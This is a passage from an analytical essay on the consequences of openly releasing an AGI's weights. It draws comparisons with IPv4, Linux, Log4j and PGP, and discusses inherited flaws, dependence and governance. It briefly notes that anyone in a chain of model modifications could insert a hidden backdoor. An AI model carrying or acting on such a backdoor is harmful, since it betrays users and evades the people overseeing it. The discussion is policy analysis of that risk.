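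An AGI could do much of this work itself, for example by rewriting the connections to other software and comparing the new model's answers with the old one's. What it had learned while working for a company might be harder to transfer. A new AGI could read this knowledge if the company had stored it in ordinary files, but if the company had fine-tuned it into the weights, it would have to train the new model as well. In Stanford HAI's article on open models, James Landay wants people to be able to carry their data and history from one platform to another. He is mainly worried about closed services, but this would also make it easier to leave an open AGI.

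### What gathers around a popular model

At any one time, a great many models are built on a few base models, although the most popular base model changes. Constellation Research quotes a Hugging Face report from August 2026 that counts 151,448 models derived from Qwen, 4.7 times as many as from Llama, with about 200 more appearing every day. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that Qwen had over 300,000 derivatives. These totals depend heavily on what people count. Hugging Face's ratio implies about 32,000 models derived from Llama, but AI Frontiers reported 140,000 a year earlier.

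Qwen also leads by other measures. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that, among this year's research papers that used a single, open model family, 49.9% used Qwen. According to Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, overtaking Qwen in overall adoption in 2026 looked impossible.

A lead like this lasts partly because of other people's work. The third-largest source of derived models in Hugging Face's count is Unsloth, a community account that publishes compressed models and versions ready for fine-tuning, many of them based on Qwen. A student starting a project will often choose the model that already has tutorials and a version that fits on a laptop. An open AGI would attract far more of this work, since people could use the AGI to do it.

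Some conventions outlast any one model family. Lambert and Brand note that models with 32 billion and 70 billion weights have been standard for years because those sizes suit common hardware. Software can also keep an old model in use. Longpre and colleagues found that vLLM, a popular program for running AI models, still automatically downloads a small, outdated Meta model for testing, although hardly anybody uses it for anything else.

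The protocols that agents use to deal with each other would probably be the most internet-like part. In 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect models to tools and data, and its competitors adopted it. Google followed in 2025 with a protocol for communication between agents. If one company's AGI is to buy steel from another's, the two need a common way to prove whom they represent, agree a price and record the contract. Each company gains by using the same rules as everybody else. Even if it could replace its AGI in a weekend, it would need other companies to move with it to new rules, much as a network considering IPv6 depends on other networks adopting it.

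Mistakes in these protocols could therefore last for decades. The engineers who chose IPv4's address length in the 1970s thought they were designing an experiment. An agent protocol with no reliable way to identify an agent's owner might be just as hard to correct. Landay wants agents whose builders, loyalties and actions other people can verify. It would be much easier to require this before millions of agents were using a protocol that didn't support it.

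### The comparison with Linux

The July 2026 industry letter on open weights, which Microsoft and many other companies signed, instead compares them with open-source software, which it credits with creating "a shared foundation of knowledge". The best-known example is Linux, an operating system that Linus Torvalds first published in 1991. It now runs most of the world's servers and, as part of Android, most of its phones. Programmers at competing companies send in improvements, and maintainers review them and add the ones they accept to a version everyone can use, so a ten-line fix by one company can protect all the others.

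Model weights are harder for many people to maintain together than code is. An experienced programmer can read ten lines of Linux and judge whether they are correct, but nobody can check a model's ten billion weights by reading them. Improvements don't accumulate either. People have made well over 100,000 models from Qwen and can sometimes merge two of them, but no version combines everybody's work. The next big improvement usually comes when Alibaba trains a new model.

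Linux also has contributors who would carry on if any one company left. As Taboga notes, open models are products that companies publish for strategic reasons, and a company's strategy can change. RedMonk calls open weights "a tactic, not a business model", and describes several developers that have moved between open and closed releases. In 2025 Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, told analysts, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." A year later, Amazon released a large open model. A country that planned to depend on the next release would want more assurance than a company's current strategy provides.

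The history of open-source software is a better guide to where the money would go. Free software didn't end paid software. Taboga describes how companies began charging for hosting, security and support, and how Microsoft, once openly hostile to Linux, came to offer it on its own cloud. If an open AGI followed this pattern, the weights would be free, and companies would charge for chips, reliability and legal responsibility. A hospital, for example, often needs a supplier it can hold to a contract, and a downloaded file doesn't come with one. Most people might therefore reach the AGI through a company, much as they reach the internet through a provider.

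### Log4j and inherited flaws

When many people share software, they also share its faults. Log4j is a free component that Java programs use to record events. In December 2021, the public learned of a flaw, present since 2013, that let an attacker take over a server by getting it to record a specially written piece of text. Many companies struggled to find out whether it affected them, because Log4j was often buried inside another component. The maintainers, mostly volunteers, quickly published a fix, but it was incomplete and they had to publish more. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated the episode, expected vulnerable copies to stay in use for a decade or longer.

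Something similar could happen with an AGI. Tse and colleagues warn that when many applications use the same few base models, a bias or weakness in one model can cause failures in many places at once. The model's developer can publish a fix, but can't make anyone adopt it. Casper and colleagues add that open models are often modified in many stages across several countries. Any participant could insert a backdoor, a hidden way to trigger harmful behaviour, and investigators would struggle to work out who was responsible.

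*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traced the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. Some trees had many generations, and relatives resembled each other closely. One IBM model had 146 descendants. The resemblance makes inherited flaws likely, although it doesn't measure them directly.

Fixes can get lost as developers build new models from earlier ones. If each developer in a chain has an 80% chance of passing on a fix, a model three steps from the original has only a 51% chance of receiving it (0.8³).

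An AGI would also be harder to repair than Log4j. A company could usually install the corrected version of Log4j without rewriting the rest of its program, but a company that had fine-tuned an AGI would have to repeat the fine-tuning and testing on the corrected weights. The developer might not know how to correct the flaw, because there may be no identifiable part of the model that causes it.

Using several AGIs would lower the risk of widespread damage. Suppose 100 hospitals use AGIs, and each separately built AGI has a 10% chance of a serious hidden flaw. On average, ten hospitals will have a flawed one, however many AGIs they choose between. But if they all use the same AGI, there is a 10% chance that all 100 have the flaw. If they divide evenly between ten AGIs, the chance that at least half have a flawed one is below 0.2%. This assumes the flaws are unrelated, and the real chance would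 be higher because developers train on much of the same data.

### What happened to PGP

Strong encryption is a closer parallel for a government that wants to take back an AGI. In 1991, the American programmer Phil Zimmermann published Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that let ordinary people encrypt their email well enough to keep governments from reading it. Copies soon spread abroad. US export law treated strong encryption as a munition, and prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years before dropping the case in 1996 without charges.

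Meanwhile, MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book. Export rules didn't restrict printed books, so people abroad could scan the pages and rebuild the program. By the time the government greatly relaxed its rules in 2000, online shopping and banking depended on strong encryption, and American companies were losing sales to foreign competitors who could supply it.

Export law failed to recall PGP, and it would do no better with an AGI's weights. But an AGI would be much harder to recreate without a copy. Mathematicians had already published the methods behind PGP, so a good programmer could have written a new version, while very few organisations could rebuild an AGI. A government would also have more influence over people who had a copy, because a large AGI needs expensive chips, whereas PGP ran on any home computer.

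PGP also shows that something can be permanently available without becoming a shared layer. Anyone can still download a compatible program, but very few people use one to encrypt their email. Encryption became part of everyday life when browser makers built a separate protocol into their products and people used it without noticing. The mathematics and the widely adopted standard mattered more than Zimmermann's program.

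### Which part would last

A particular AGI would probably not remain the common base for long. Llama went from the most popular base for new models to a minor one in about 18 months, and an open AGI would probably be replaced the same way once somebody published a better one.

The exception would be if nobody openly released a newer AGI. Governments might ban further releases after a disaster, or the next system might be too expensive for any company to give away. People who wanted an AGI that no one could withdraw would then have to keep using the last one. They might spend decades working around its weaknesses, as engineers have done with IPv4.

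The level of capability would be much more durable. After a release, anyone with enough computing power could count on having at least that AGI's abilities, whatever happened to its developer. Later models would raise this minimum, and probably only a lasting shortage of chips would lower it. This also worries people who want to keep an AGI closed, because the minimum would include any harmful abilities the AGI had.

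Most of the tools built around the models would be replaced as the models are, but the standards for connecting agents could last as long as IPv4 has, though nobody can say yet which standards those will be. They might not require an open release, since closed AGIs would also need to communicate. But an open release would give them many more independent users and make them harder for one company to control.

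### Dependence on an AGI

Society could become too dependent on an AGI to give it up, even if somebody found a way to delete every copy. If an AGI read all of a country's medical scans, hospitals would have little reason to train radiologists. Suppose that each year 10% of the remaining radiologists retired or lost the skill, and nobody replaced them. After ten years 35% would be left, and after twenty years 12%. Since it takes over a decade to train a radiologist, a government that discovered a serious flaw in the AGI in the twentieth year couldn't quickly go back to human experts. It might have to keep using the flawed system while it looked for another.

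People could depend just as much on a closed AGI, but its developer or the developer's government can cut customers off, which gives a careful hospital a reason to keep some human staff as a backup. An open release would remove that danger and part of the reason for keeping a backup, so people might come to depend on the open AGI more completely. They could at least switch versions at their own pace, running the old one while they tested its replacement, whereas customers of a closed service have to move when the developer retires a model.

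Some of this dependence is avoidable. A health service could have people read a tenth of all scans to keep their skills up, much as airlines have pilots practise flying by hand. But the expense would be hard to defend in years when nothing went wrong.

### Who would look after it

Several organisations share the work of running the internet. The Internet Engineering Task Force writes protocols in meetings and on mailing lists that anyone can join. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) coordinates website names and addresses, and regional registries such as APNIC distribute the addresses. None of them can order a company to adopt a new standard. APNIC says the internet is not a "command economy", and one drawback of this is that IPv6 has spread slowly.

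Organisations like these could manage agent protocols well, because companies that compete in everything else still need common rules. They might even have some power to enforce them. Two websites can't use the same name, so somebody has to keep the official list of names, and whoever keeps it can remove one. Similarly, if an agent needed a registered identity to open a bank account or sign a contract, whoever kept the register could suspend a dangerous agent's identity. That would do little about copies that used stolen identities or had no need to deal with legitimate businesses.

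The internet's arrangements would be much less help with the AGI itself. A weights file works without being registered anywhere. An open AGI would also lack the internet's way of funding improvements, in which each network owner buys its own equipment and charges its own customers. If 40 countries agreed to keep an open AGI up to date for $2 billion a year, or $50 million each, any of them could refuse to pay and still download the result. Landay would like universities to build leading open systems, because they can plan beyond a product cycle and publish their work for others to check, but they would still need somebody to pay for the chips.

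Repairs would involve even more people. If the original developer found a flaw, the companies that had adapted the AGI, the sites that hosted it and the businesses that used it would all have to act. Tse and colleagues say it is still unsettled who is responsible when someone modifies an open model to cause harm.

Every product could name the base model inside it, much as some governments now ask software suppliers to list their components. This would be inexpensive, and companies could then find out within minutes whether a newly discovered flaw might affect them, which many couldn't do with Log4j. Finding the cause of a flaw would be harder if the developer had kept the training data secret, which is becoming more common. Longpre and colleagues found that models with available training data accounted for 79.3% of downloads in 2022 but only 39% in 2025.

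If nobody could repair the flaw, no authority could take the AGI out of service everywhere. Each government could forbid its own hospitals and banks to use it, but each owner would decide whether to comply. Those with no good alternative would be the most likely to keep it running.
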